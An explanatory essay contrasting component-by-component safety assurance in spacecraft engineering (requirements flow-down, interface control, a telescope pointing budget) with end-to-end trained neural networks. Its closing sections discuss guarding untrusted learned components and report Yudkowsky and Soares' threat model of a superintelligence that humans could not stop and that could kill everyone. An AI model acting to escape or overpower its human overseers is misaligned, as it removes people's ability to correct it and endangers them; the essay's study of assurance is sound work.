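# Decomposable subsystems versus end-to-end trained neural networks in safety assurance

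## Assurance, components and end-to-end training

Safety assurance means justifying a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated bound. Engineers who build spacecraft and aircraft do much of this by dividing the system into parts, writing requirements for each part, checking the parts one at a time, and then checking how they fit together. A neural network trained end to end does not come divided into such parts. Its developers choose a task and a measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers together until the network performs the whole task, from raw input to final output. Carmakers and AI companies already use such networks, aviation researchers are studying them, and engineers disagree about how much of the older method still works.

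### What it means to assure a system

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will behave harmfully very rarely or not at all. "Rarely" must be given as a number, such as one failure in a million demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. For computer-controlled machinery whose failure can kill, they put the usual standard at less than one failure in a billion demands. They also propose a rough scale, which they admit is speculative, that grades assurance by the failure rate it can support: about one in a thousand for weak assurance, one in a million for modest, one in a billion for strong, and perhaps one in a trillion where people speak of risks to human existence.

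Making a system more reliable is different from assuring it. A developer may halve a model's error rate and still be unable to justify an estimate of how often it will fail in service.

The very small numbers come from aviation, where regulators require that no failure preventing safe flight and landing be expected in the combined operating life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 100 million to a billion flights. Cars kill far more people, with a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles in the United States, so a self-driving car ten times safer would still have about one per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept that rate, and think a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers is plausible.

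Testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates this low, because the failure-free running time needed is far longer than any test programme. Engineers therefore also rely on knowledge of the design. They work out what could go wrong, how the design prevents or limits it, and whether the builders implemented the design correctly. If this examination gives them good reason to think the system contains few or no faults, a feasible amount of testing supports a much stronger conclusion than it would for a system whose design is unknown. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for near-complete understanding of the system, and this requirement, more than the need for testing, makes neural networks hard to assure.

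A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It has a claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and test results, analyses or measurements at the bottom. Engineers explain in the argument why the lower claims together are enough to establish the one above.

### Components, interfaces and two kinds of checking

A component is a part of a system that has its own requirements and can be tested separately from the rest. An interface is the boundary across which two components exchange force, power, heat, data or commands.

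An electric kettle, for example, has a heating element, a base that supplies mains current, and a switch that cuts the current when the water boils. In many kettles, steam travels down a channel to a strip made of two metals, which bends as it heats and breaks the circuit. The manufacturer might require the switch to open within ten seconds of steam reaching the strip. An engineer can test that on a bench with a jet of steam, without the rest of the kettle. The channel is the interface, and it must deliver enough steam to the strip, hot enough and soon enough.

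Verification checks that a product meets its specification. A kettle's shut-off switch passes if every switch in a large batch opens within ten seconds. Validation checks that the product does what its users need in real use, which for a kettle requires watching people make tea. Some of them will leave the lid open, so the steam escapes, the strip that trips the switch stays cool, and the kettle keeps boiling even though every component has met its specification. NASA says verification proves that "the product was done right" and validation proves that "the right product was done".

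Checking the parts one by one would not have found the open lid. According to *System Verification*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, verifying an assembly means checking every interface and interaction between its elements. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish accidents that begin with a broken component from what they call system failures, in which components that work as required combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Their examples include the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which automatic flight-control software played a part.

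The kettle's designers can respond by adding a second cut-out beneath the element that opens if the kettle boils dry. The top-level claim of their safety case might then be that the kettle will not start a fire in ordinary domestic use. Two supporting claims would be that the steam switch stops normal boiling and that the dry-boil cut-out acts when the steam switch does not, each supported by bench tests and trials with the lid up. The new cut-out can also fail, which creates further hazards, so the designers have to repeat the hazard analysis.

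Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks. Engineers show that the specification captures the requirements, that the finished product matches the specification, and that any part of the product that no requirement calls for does no unacceptable harm. In their example of the third task, a program may need a few trigonometric functions, but the programmer installs the entire library, so somebody has to show that the rest of it is harmless.

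Dividing a system into components reduces the effort all of this takes. Designers can put the dangerous functions into a few small components, isolate them, and concentrate their effort there. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, which treats software as a hierarchy of interacting components. The paper gives two reasons why the hierarchy matters for safety: human assessors can follow a complex system more easily, and analysts can prove things about the parts and combine the proofs. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a framework for checking systems that contain learned components, describes another benefit of division: engineers need to re-test or re-verify only the components that have changed. It links this saving to machine learning in particular, because developers often retrain learned components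 on new data. Spacecraft programmes take division furthest, passing requirements down through many levels of components.

### How end-to-end training works

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called weights or parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list to the next layer. Nobody writes the weights by hand. An optimisation process finds the useful patterns at every layer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In a network for images, early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to faces.

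Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are useless. The developer supplies an objective, usually a single number L that measures how wrong the output is. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates the gradient, which is how much L would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this for a very large number of examples. Training is end to end when it adjusts all of the network's parameters together against one objective, from raw input to final output.

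A network cut into two halves shows what this does to the idea of a part. Let the first half turn an input x into an intermediate result h = f(x; u), where u stands for its weights, and let the second half turn h into an output y = g(h; v), with weights v. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the first half is

∂L/∂u = (∂L/∂y) · (∂g/∂h) · (∂f/∂u)

and the update is u ← u − η ∂L/∂u, where η is a small step size. The middle factor, ∂g/∂h, depends on v. So the direction in which the first half changes depends on the current state of the second half, and the second half in turn adapts to whatever h the first half currently produces. The objective scores only y. Nothing in the procedure states what h ought to contain, although h is exactly what crosses the boundary between the halves. An engineer who wanted to verify the first half by itself would have nothing to check it against.

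Designers often give regions of a network intended roles, such as vision or memory. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) points out that end-to-end training does not make a module learn its role, or only its role. Glasmachers also measured how strongly modules interfere with one another during training. Each module had only 94 weights and had to reproduce its input, one of ten symbols. A single module learned this easily, but each further module stacked on top multiplied the training effort by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. Developers have since trained far larger networks end to end, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method has a limit. It is better evidence of the coupling in the equation above, because so small a case leaves few other explanations.

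The coupling is also part of the appeal of end-to-end training. Glasmachers notes that every training step serves the final goal, and that developers do not need to invent a separate objective for each stage or label intermediate results by hand.

Developers train general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, end to end in more than one stage. They first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, then refine it with curated examples and rewards for good answers. The objective changes between stages, but each stage adjusts a single network that already does the whole job. Users rarely get that network on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. The report also mentions filters that developers can add around a model to block harmful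 inputs or outputs.

### Monolithic and modular systems

A monolithic model is one trained network that performs the whole task without separately specified parts. A modular architecture is a system of separately built parts, some of them perhaps learned, joined by designed interfaces. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye describe both designs for a car that must keep its lane on a highway and match its speed to the traffic. In the monolithic version, a single network takes in camera and radar signals and outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The modular version has one module that detects vehicles by camera, another that detects them by radar, a third that fuses the two, and others that find lanes, choose a manoeuvre such as following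 the car ahead, and turn the manoeuvre into the same two numbers. Several of these modules may themselves be neural networks. Each of those is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data, but it still has a job that a person can name and a test engineer can examine. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua trace the monolithic approach to driving back to a 1989 system.

Some developers combine the two approaches by keeping designed modules with explicit interfaces and training them jointly, passing gradients back across the interfaces. Although the car still has separate modules, its perception module has adapted to one particular planning module, much as u adapts to v above, so a new planner may require retesting perception as well. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) presents modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning and a structured middle path as the options for makers of autonomous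 vehicles, and lists safety validation among the things the choice affects.

Programmers develop a conventional program by refining requirements into a precise specification and the specification into code. NASA researcher Goodloe stresses in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that aviation engineers must be able to trace each step back to the original requirements. For the most critical aviation software, test engineers must also show that their tests make every decision in the code take each of its possible outcomes. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is to check that the tests activate every neuron, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful. He writes that in neural networks "the data is the algorithm". Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, draws a similar contrast in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He writes that an ordinary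 program does something because a person programmed it to, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

This makes Bloomfield and Rushby's third verification task especially difficult. An engineer can list the functions in the software library that no requirement called for, but nobody can yet sort a trained network's weights into those that serve a requirement and those that do something else.

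The dispute is whether a system can still be verified part by part when the whole system, or its most important part, is a single trained network. A car that runs on one network from camera to steering wheel is close to the first case. The second includes a car with conventional brakes and a learned pedestrian detector, and a chatbot with filters around its model. Researchers are still proposing answers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda published this October, recommends focusing verification on whatever has an explicit specification, such as contracts and guardrails at the interfaces, rather than trying to verify the model completely.

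Five views have taken shape, and a person can hold more than one of them:

- End-to-end training breaks verification by parts, because the trained network has no stable units that could carry requirements of their own, as Salay and colleagues argue for road vehicles.
- Developers should build critical systems from separate learned modules joined by designed interfaces, the approach for which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue in driving.
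- Developers should place little trust in the learned component and put a guard around it, a simpler and better-assured mechanism that checks or overrides it while it runs, which is the arrangement Bloomfield and Rushby favour.
- Researchers can find working parts inside a trained network, or train networks to have them, and examine those, a hope that draws on the interpretability research Amodei describes.
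- Evaluators should judge the system only as a whole, by its behaviour in tests and its record in use, whatever its insides look like.

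## How spacecraft requirements are divided, verified and joined

Spacecraft engineers start from a mission's purpose, write requirements and divide them down to the smallest part, then build, check and join the parts on the way back up. The *Systems Engineering Handbook* (NASA, 2016) gives advice on this process, and *NASA Systems Engineering Processes and Requirements* (NASA, 2023) sets the binding rules. NASA issued the current version of the rules in July 2023 and lists it as valid until July 2028.

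The rules name 17 processes. Engineers apply four design processes at every level from the top down, and a second group from the bottom up to make, check and hand over products. Eight management processes, including interface and change control, run alongside these. A project can trim the processes to suit its size and the risk it accepts if an engineering authority approves.

### From expectations to requirements

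Engineers first collect what scientists, operators, the organisation paying for the mission and others involved want from it, which NASA calls stakeholder expectations. They write a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system at each stage of its life, and agree with the stakeholders on how to judge success.

Astronomers may want an orbiting telescope that takes sharp pictures of faint galaxies, but engineers can't test "sharp pictures" as it stands. Once they know how long each exposure lasts and how much detail the camera can record, they can write a testable requirement, such as that the spacecraft shall keep the telescope pointed within 10 arcseconds of its target during an exposure. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and ten arcseconds is about the width of a one-metre object seen from 20 kilometres away.

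In the handbook chapter *Technical Requirements Definition*, NASA asks engineers to put a single "shall" in each requirement and to record the reason for it. Anyone who wants to relax a required value years later needs that record to know what depended on it. Functional requirements state what a product must do, performance requirements state how well it must do it, and interface requirements state what must pass between one product and another. Some requirements, including many on safety and on the environment the craft must survive, apply to the whole product rather than to any single part.

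Reviewers then check whether each requirement is correctly written, technically sound, feasible, free of duplication and possible to verify, and whether it gives the stakeholders what they wanted. NASA also warns design teams against relying only on the written requirements, because a designer can follow a requirement's exact wording and still misunderstand it. Once the customer and engineers agree on the requirements, they fix them as a baseline, and any later change has to go through a formal process.

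### Dividing the requirements

Engineers next work out what functions the system needs. NASA calls this logical decomposition, and many engineers call it functional analysis. To stay on target, the imaginary telescope has to measure where it is pointing, compare that with where it should be pointing, turn itself, and stay aligned with the sensor that does the measuring. Engineers can break each of these functions down further. They then assign the functions to physical products, arranged in a tree called the product breakdown structure. The spacecraft is at the top, subsystems such as power and propulsion are below it, and single units such as batteries are lower still.

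The tree of functions rarely matches the tree of products. Pointing depends on a star tracker (a camera that works out the craft's orientation from the stars), the wheels or thrusters that turn the craft, and the stiffness of the structure connecting them. Engineers decide how much of the 10 arcseconds to allow each, usually giving the larger shares to whatever is hardest to make accurate. They call this requirements flow-down. Once designers settle on a solution at one level, its requirements become the starting point for the level below, and the procedure repeats.

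Engineers record the links between levels so that they can follow them in both directions, as NASA requires of every project. Following the links downward shows whether every requirement is assigned to some part, and following them upward shows why each low-level requirement exists. A requirement with no parent is either a mistake or a sign that the designers added something nobody asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby's third verification task has to catch this kind of excess.

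### The thrust vector controller

Many rockets steer by tilting, or gimbaling, an engine so that part of its thrust pushes sideways and turns the vehicle. The thrust vector controller, or TVC, moves the engine, and NASA's handbook uses it to show how a vague statement becomes a set of measurable ones. The original is "The TVC shall provide vehicle control about the pitch and yaw axes", where pitch is the nose moving up and down and yaw is the nose moving from side to side. A test engineer could do little with this because it leaves out how far, how fast and with how much force the engine has to move. NASA's design team would replace it with four requirements.

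| What the controller must do | Required value | Range that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt the engine, at most | 9 ± 0.1 degrees | 8.9 to 9.1 degrees |
| Tilt it at a rate of, at most | 5 ± 0.3 degrees per second | 4.7 to 5.3 degrees per second |
| Push with a force of | 40,000 ± 500 pounds | 39,500 to 40,500 pounds |
| Respond to commands at a frequency of | 20 ± 0.1 hertz | 19.9 to 20.1 hertz |

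At 9 degrees, about 16% of the engine's thrust acts sideways. At 5 degrees per second, the engine takes 1.8 seconds to move from its central position to the 9-degree limit. The frequency applies to commands that keep reversing direction, and 20 hertz means 20 complete back-and-forth movements each second.

The four numbers also limit one another. An engine that swings A degrees either side of centre at f cycles per second reaches a top speed of 2πfA degrees per second. If the top speed is 5 degrees per second, then at 20 hertz A can be at most 5 / (2π × 20), or about 0.04 degrees. The controller can therefore make large corrections or very fast ones, but not both at once, and the vehicle's steering software has to work within this limit.

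Even these requirements leave questions open. "A maximum of 9 degrees" could mean that the engine must be able to reach 9 degrees or that it must never exceed 9 degrees. The frequency requirement does not specify how closely the engine must follow a 20-hertz command. Somebody would have to settle both points before writing a test, which is one reason NASA wants requirements reviewed before anyone designs to them.

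*Considerations for Thrust Vector Control (TVC) In-Flight Load Predictions* (Stepp, 2020) describes how engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center predict the load on an actuator, the device that pushes the engine. They add up the steady and slowly changing loads over the engine's whole range of movement, convert the total twisting force into a push on each actuator, and take the largest value. The force an actuator needs therefore depends on the angle the engine must reach, so if the designers raised the limit from 9 degrees to 10, they would have to redo the calculation.

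Flow-down continues below these four numbers. Suppose the designers choose a hydraulic actuator, in which oil under pressure drives a piston, and a supply pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). To push with 40,000 pounds, the piston needs an area of 13.33 square inches. Ignoring friction, the allowance of 500 pounds either way becomes 500 / 13.33, or 37.5 psi, so the pump has to deliver between 2,962.5 and 3,037.5 psi. The company that makes the pump needs only that pressure range and doesn't need to know about the engine. An engineer can trace the range up to the force, then to steering the vehicle, and then to the mission.

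That calculation gave the whole allowance to the pump. If the piston's area can also vary by 1% in manufacture, that alone can change the force by 400 of the allowed 500 pounds, and the pump is left with about plus or minus 7.5 psi. Whoever writes the two requirements has to divide one tolerance between two suppliers, and the supplier with the smaller share will probably charge more.

### Interfaces and the documents that control them

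The hydraulic line between pump and piston is an interface, and a spacecraft has many. In *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control*, Lalli, Kastner and Hartt (1997) have engineers find them by breaking the system's functions into smaller ones and drawing what flows between them. They recommend an N-squared diagram for sorting the interfaces into electrical, mechanical, software and supplied-service ones. The engineers write the parts along the diagonal of a square grid and use every other cell for whatever one part passes to another. Ten parts leave 90 cells, one for each direction between each pair. Most will be empty, and leaving a cell empty amounts to claiming that the one part has no effect on the other.

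Engineers agree on the form, units and limits of what crosses each boundary and record them in an interface control document. NASA's *Interface Requirements Document Outline* lists the headings for a companion document, which sets out an interface's requirements and has much of the same content. For a hydraulic thrust vector controller, those headings would produce entries like the following.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the document would record |
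|---|---|---|
| Actuator and engine | Force and movement | Position of the attachment points, the coordinate system used to describe them, greatest load in each direction, stiffness of the joint |
| Actuator and rocket structure | The equal and opposite force, vibration | Location of the mounts, loads the structure must accept, vibration levels on each side |
| Hydraulic supply and actuator | Oil under pressure | Pressure range, flow, temperature, type of connector |
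| Flight computer and controller electronics | Commands, position readings | Data format, units, timing, error checks, which direction of tilt counts as positive |
| Power supply and controller electronics | Electric current | Voltage, average and peak current, grounding |
| Controller and its surroundings | Heat, noise, radio interference | Limits on what the controller may give off and on what it must withstand |

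Teams building separate parts need to agree on units, tolerances and coordinate systems. If one team counts a tilt to the left as positive and another counts it as negative, the engine will turn the rocket the wrong way, even if each part is good on its own.

The European rules are stricter about some of this. ECSS, a joint body of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations, writes standards for its members' space projects. *Interface management* (2024) calls for a description of how an interface behaves both in normal use and when something has gone wrong. For electrical connections, engineers must specify the voltage and current that equipment could send down the line if it fails, and the voltage and current it must survive if its neighbour fails. They then know the worst effect that a fault in one unit can have on the next. ECSS added many of its electrical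 requirements in the 2024 revision and has not yet written detailed ones for mechanical interface documents.

Lalli and colleagues found that seldom more than half of the technical information in an interface control document was needed to control the interface. They recommend that engineers describe only the boundary and leave the inner workings of each part to its maker. ECSS, however, calls for the electrical document for a unit to include its overall circuit diagram, or a reference to one. The standard gives no reason, but a likely one is that what comes out of a connector during a fault depends on the circuit behind it. For electronics, at least, a description of the boundary alone may not give the makers of neighbouring parts enough information.

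The people who must agree on an interface often work for different companies. NASA's handbook chapter *Interface Management* describes an interface working group, a technical team with members from every side of the boundary that plans the interface work and makes sure it is done. Where an interface needs approval from all sides, NASA requires the approval to be unanimous. Lalli and colleagues likewise say that neither party may change an agreed design without negotiating with the other.

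Engineers agree on an interface in stages, because nobody knows all the numbers at the start. Lalli and colleagues call a missing piece of information a void. They want engineers to record every void, put rough bounds on the missing value, and tighten the bounds to a schedule. On their timetable, the interface document is about 80% complete at the preliminary design review, when reviewers judge the proposed design, and 99% complete near the critical design review, when they judge the finished design. ECSS has two formal stages. An interface control document is first "controlled", meaning engineers can still change it fairly easily. Once everyone involved has signed it, it is "frozen" and manufacturing can begin. A supplier who wants to change a frozen document must submit a formal proposal, which the others must sign before anyone acts on it.

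*Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project* (Vipavetz, Shull and colleagues, 2016) describes the design of MISSE-X, a platform for exposing new materials to space on the outside of the International Space Station. Its interfaces would change during the planned mission. On the way up, in the unpressurised trunk of a SpaceX Dragon capsule, it would need only enough electricity to survive. Once on the station, it would also need to receive commands and send data to Earth, and it could have no sharp edges, because a spacewalking astronaut might have to handle it.

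The MISSE-X team wrote interface requirements in matching pairs, one for each side of the interface, and gave each requirement an owner who was responsible for it until the end of the project. Vipavetz and colleagues reject requirements of the form "the system shall interface per document XYZ", because they make the builder responsible for verifying everything in the document. Because the station's own documents kept changing, the team copied the relevant sections into its requirements database and updated the copies whenever the station programme approved a revision, so engineers didn't have to search for the current version.

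Most of this advice comes from practitioners' experience. Lalli and colleagues, for example, drew their guidelines from highly successful programmes, so the guidelines cannot show how often other programmes took the same steps and failed.

### Verifying the parts and joining them

Engineers choose from four methods for checking each requirement. Vipavetz and colleagues record the choice next to the requirement, along with the requirement's reason, parent and owner, and the part that has to meet it.

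- In a test, engineers run the product under controlled conditions and take measurements. They could mount the actuator against a rig that pushes back and record whether the force stays between 39,500 and 40,500 pounds.
- In a demonstration, they operate the product and watch whether it does what it should, without detailed measurement. A technician might show that a crew can replace the actuator with the tools available at the launch pad.
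- In an inspection, they examine the product or its drawings, for instance to confirm that the hydraulic connector is the agreed type.
- In an analysis, they calculate. They might do this for the temperature of the actuator after several minutes of engine firing in a vacuum, or for the load on it at hundreds of engine positions, since no rig could try them all.

Spacecraft engineers have to rely partly on analysis, because no ground laboratory can reproduce a whole flight. The analysis is only as accurate as its model, so they compare the model with tests wherever they can.

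Under NASA's rules, integration means assembling lower-level products that have already passed verification and validation into the product one level above. The team then verifies and validates that larger product and hands it up to the next level. This repeats until the product is the whole spacecraft, which the team delivers to the customer.

ECSS sets the order in which interfaces are verified. Engineers first compare the interface control document with the interface requirements. Before delivering its product, each supplier then shows that its own side complies. Finally, the customer joins the two sides and checks them together, with the suppliers' help. Any stand-alone check must succeed before the joint check of the same interface begins. This order helps with diagnosis because, if the pump and the actuator each pass separately but fail together, engineers can begin by looking at the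 connection between them, the assumptions each supplier made about the other, or something nobody wrote down.

### A pointing budget

The imaginary telescope shows how the last of these can happen. Its engineers have 10 arcseconds of pointing error to share out. They allow 5 for the star tracker, 6 for the control system that turns the craft, and 4 for thermal distortion, the bending of the structure as sunlight warms one side of it. The three add up to 15, which looks like too much, but independent errors seldom all reach their worst in the same direction at the same moment. Engineers therefore commonly combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

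√(5² + 6² + 4²) = √77 ≈ 8.8 arcseconds

The design passes. It even has room for another independent error of up to 4.8 arcseconds, since 77 + 4.8² is almost exactly 100.

Now suppose that the sunlight which bends the structure also warms the star tracker and shifts its optics, pushing the measurement off in the same direction. The two errors rise and fall together, so they no longer tend to cancel. In the worst case they simply add, to 9 arcseconds, and only the control error remains independent:

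√((5 + 4)² + 6²) = √117 ≈ 10.8 arcseconds

The telescope fails its requirement, although the star tracker stayed within 5 arcseconds, the control system within 6 and the structure within 4.

Even a partial correlation between the two heat-driven errors can push the total past 10 arcseconds. If ρ is their correlation, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for moving in step, the total is √(77 + 40ρ), which exceeds 10 arcseconds once ρ exceeds 0.575. Neither the star tracker's supplier nor the people who analyse the structure can find ρ by studying their own part alone, because it describes a relation between the two. Finding it requires heating both parts together or calculating how heat passes from one to the other.

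Engineers who know about the problem can fix it easily. They can leave the control system at 6 arcseconds and cut the combined allowance for the star tracker and the structure from 9 to 8, which brings the total to exactly 10. They could also insulate the star tracker. Or they could guard against every possible dependence by making all three allowances add up to 10, but each part would then have to be a third more accurate, and most of that extra accuracy would be unnecessary if the errors turned out to be independent.

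Lalli and colleagues warn that an interface can involve parts that never touch. For example, sound from one component can travel through the structure to another, and a part that swings out during operation needs a clear path past its neighbours. Spacecraft have been lost even though their parts had passed every check.

### The four conditions for decomposition

Verification by parts always uses the same form of argument. For a system with a requirement R and two parts, A and B, engineers show separately that each part meets its own requirement, confirm that the boundary between them behaves as the interface document describes, and conclude that the system meets R. Four conditions have to hold for this conclusion to follow and for the method to be worth the trouble.

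Each part must have an allocated requirement to be checked against. The allocated requirements must also be sufficient, taken together, for R, and whether they are depends on how the parts combine. The allowances of 5, 6 and 4 arcseconds were tight enough for a telescope with independent errors but too loose for one whose errors moved together.

Engineers must be able to verify each part alone, whichever of the four verification methods they use. They can check the actuator without the rocket's pump by using a laboratory supply that covers the agreed pressure range. This works only because the interface document describes what the rest of the rocket will do to the actuator. If the actuator worked with only one particular pump, and nobody could explain why, engineers would have to verify the two together as a single component.

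All influence between parts must pass through declared interfaces. A star tracker that passes on the bench will perform the same way in orbit only if nothing affects it there that the bench test left out. Engineers cannot be certain they have declared every influence. ECSS asks for a complete list of an interface's technical characteristics, and warns that its own list of examples is a starting point. Because one piece of hardware can affect another in only a limited number of ways, such as force, heat, electricity, radiation and the movement of material, spacecraft engineers can check each in turn to see whether it crosses the boundary. Joint tests then catch some of the influences they missed.

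A change to one part must leave the verification of the others valid. Suppose the supplier replaces the pump. If the new one delivers between 2,962.5 and 3,037.5 psi, and pressure is the only way in which a pump affects the actuator, the old actuator tests still count. This follows largely from having declared every influence, but the engineers must also have verified the actuator for the whole range that the interface document allows. If they tested it only at the 3,000 psi that the old pump happened to deliver, they would have to test it again for a new pump at 2,970 psi, even though that is within the agreed limits. Verifying the whole range supports a guarantee that the actuator will work with any pump that meets the interface requirements. Computer scientists write such guarantees formally and call them contracts. When a part cannot support such a guarantee, replacing its neighbour means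 verifying both again, along with every assembly that contains them.

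## The case that end-to-end training breaks verification by parts

Those who think end-to-end training breaks verification by parts say that a trained network meets none of the four conditions, and that the training method is to blame, not careless developers.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki studied ISO 26262 and found that end-to-end learning conflicts with the hierarchy of components that the standard assumes. The monolithic version of the lane-keeping software, for example, has only one component, the network itself. An assessor can check the whole network against a requirement such as "keep the car in its lane", but there are no smaller units to check separately and therefore no separate proofs to combine.

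A conflict with ISO 26262 does not settle much by itself, because a committee could rewrite the standard. The conditions for verification by parts matter more, because without them the conclusion about the whole system does not follow.

### The four conditions applied to a network

Verification by parts needs a requirement for each part. Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" when engineers can state precisely what a system must do, and so work out what would count as wrong. In his notation, if condition ψ holds when the system starts, condition φ must hold when it finishes. For the rocket actuator, ψ could be that the oil arrives within the agreed pressure range, and φ that the piston pushes with the required force. Developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write φ. Goodloe asks what a specification of a hummingbird would look like. A developer may have many gigabytes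 of bird pictures, but these examples do not define the bird.

Goodloe thinks some whole networks can have actionable specifications. Aircraft collision avoidance is one example, because engineers already know how to build a collision-avoidance system by conventional means. The case against verification by parts still holds even with a perfect specification for the whole network, because nobody divided that specification among the layers before training. What each layer does is a by-product of lowering a single error score. An engineer could study a finished layer and write down what it does, but checking the layer against that description can't reveal a fault, because a layer will always meet a requirement copied from its own behaviour.

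Engineers must also be able to test each part alone. They can run a single layer, since it takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, but they don't know which inputs to try or what outputs to expect. The engineers testing the actuator got the inputs and expected outputs from documents written before anyone built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that researchers understand neural networks at the wrong level. Their argument appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers know the arithmetic of every neuron but can't yet say what most of it is for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to explaining how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds by lecturing on quantum fields. The lecture may be correct,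 but it doesn't explain the gears. They contrast neural networks with IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose engineers could say what every number in it meant and predict with some confidence what changing one would do.

The next condition is that parts influence each other only through declared interfaces. In a neural network, the numbers one layer passes to the next, called activations, cross a boundary that nobody specified. For example, suppose the first half of a network computes h = 2x and the second half computes y = 3h, so that y = 6x, which is the right answer. Another training run might arrive at h = 4x and y = 1.5h, which also gives y = 6x. Both networks score perfectly, so the training objective doesn't favor either one. But joining the first half of the first network to the second half of the other gives y = 1.5 × 2x = 3x, half the right value, although each half worked in its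 own network.

The two halves use different scales for h, much as one supplier might measure force in pounds and another in newtons. Suppliers can look up the correct unit in the interface control document, but a network's developer has only the weights, and in a real network thousands of numbers may cross each boundary.

Because nobody declared this interface, engineers also lose an early warning of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby define an error as an incorrect value in a system's internal state, and a failure as the system departing from what it should do. In a conventional system, engineers can often detect an error and correct it before it causes a failure. Inside a trained network, they have no correct value of h to compare with. They can detect values of h unlike any seen in training, but this check may flag harmless values and miss wrong ones.

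The last condition is that a change to one part leaves the verification of the others valid. Suppose a network computes h = ux, multiplies h by a to get a braking command, and multiplies h by b to get a steering command. With u = 1, b = 2 and x = 1, the steering command is 2. The car brakes too weakly, so the developer trains the network further on braking examples, and u rises to 1.1. The steering command is now 2.2, although b has not changed, so the earlier steering tests no longer apply. Goodloe notes that engineers in civil aviation carry out safety analyses whenever a system changes. With an end-to-end network, any change may mean analysing the whole system.

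In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how this could happen at full scale. Testers find bad behaviour on some inputs, developers train it away, and new problems appear on other inputs. He calls this possibility a "whack-a-mole" dynamic and considers it more likely when the desired behaviour is hard for a model to learn.

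This part of the case is weaker than the rest because further training can change every parameter but does not have to. The developer of the toy network could hold u fixed and adjust only a, which would leave the steering unchanged, but anything wrong with h would stay wrong. Goodloe also describes reinforcement learning, in which the system keeps learning while in operation, so the network in service soon differs from the one engineers examined. Developers can avoid that too, by freezing the weights at release.

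The argument from the conditions shows only that nothing in ordinary end-to-end training keeps the functions inside a network separate. Experiments are needed to determine how entangled those functions are in a trained network.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby give up on fault avoidance

Bloomfield and Rushby reach a related conclusion from the standard of assurance that critical systems must meet. Engineers can try to keep faults out of a system, which Bloomfield and Rushby call fault avoidance. Engineers can also catch errors before they cause failures, or limit the damage from failures and recover. For aircraft controls and similar systems, fault avoidance comes first.

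Fault avoidance depends on a thorough understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "currently infeasible" for AI and machine learning. Developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment, using a large but limited set of examples, and its workings are opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which aim to provide safety guarantees for AI systems, to be speculative.

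The guarded arrangement they favour treats the whole network as one component, so they do not conclude that engineers should stop dividing systems into parts. Engineers have long used a similar method for bought-in software of uncertain origin. Even if the inside of the network cannot be verified part by part, the network may still be usable as a component of a larger system, provided the rest of the system can catch its mistakes. The word "currently" also leaves room for better understanding later.

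### A single attempt without understood parts

A guard helps only if it is strong enough to stop the component it watches. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task, and they do not expect people to be able to stop one that has gone wrong. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page on the book's website, divides AI development at the point where an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it.

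Critics often complain that this demands something unscientific, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest these critics talk to the designers of space probes. Engineers "armed with a solid understanding of what they're doing" sometimes get a machine right in an environment where they could not test it. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI research clearly lacks that understanding.

According to Steven Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names several "curses" that have struck space probes, nuclear reactors and other large projects. One reader of Yudkowsky's later post *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness Upon ASI* (2026) cites Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993. In the reader's account, vapour built up in the craft over 11 months and no sensor detected the problem. The argument is that teams that understand their parts still lose spacecraft, so teams that do not understand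 theirs should expect to do worse.

On this account, AI developers lack that understanding because they grow their models. Yudkowsky and Soares call their chapter on this "Grown, Not Crafted", and Amodei and others who build or study the models also describe them as grown. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg says that a gardener can water and weed around a tomato plant and still have no idea how it works.

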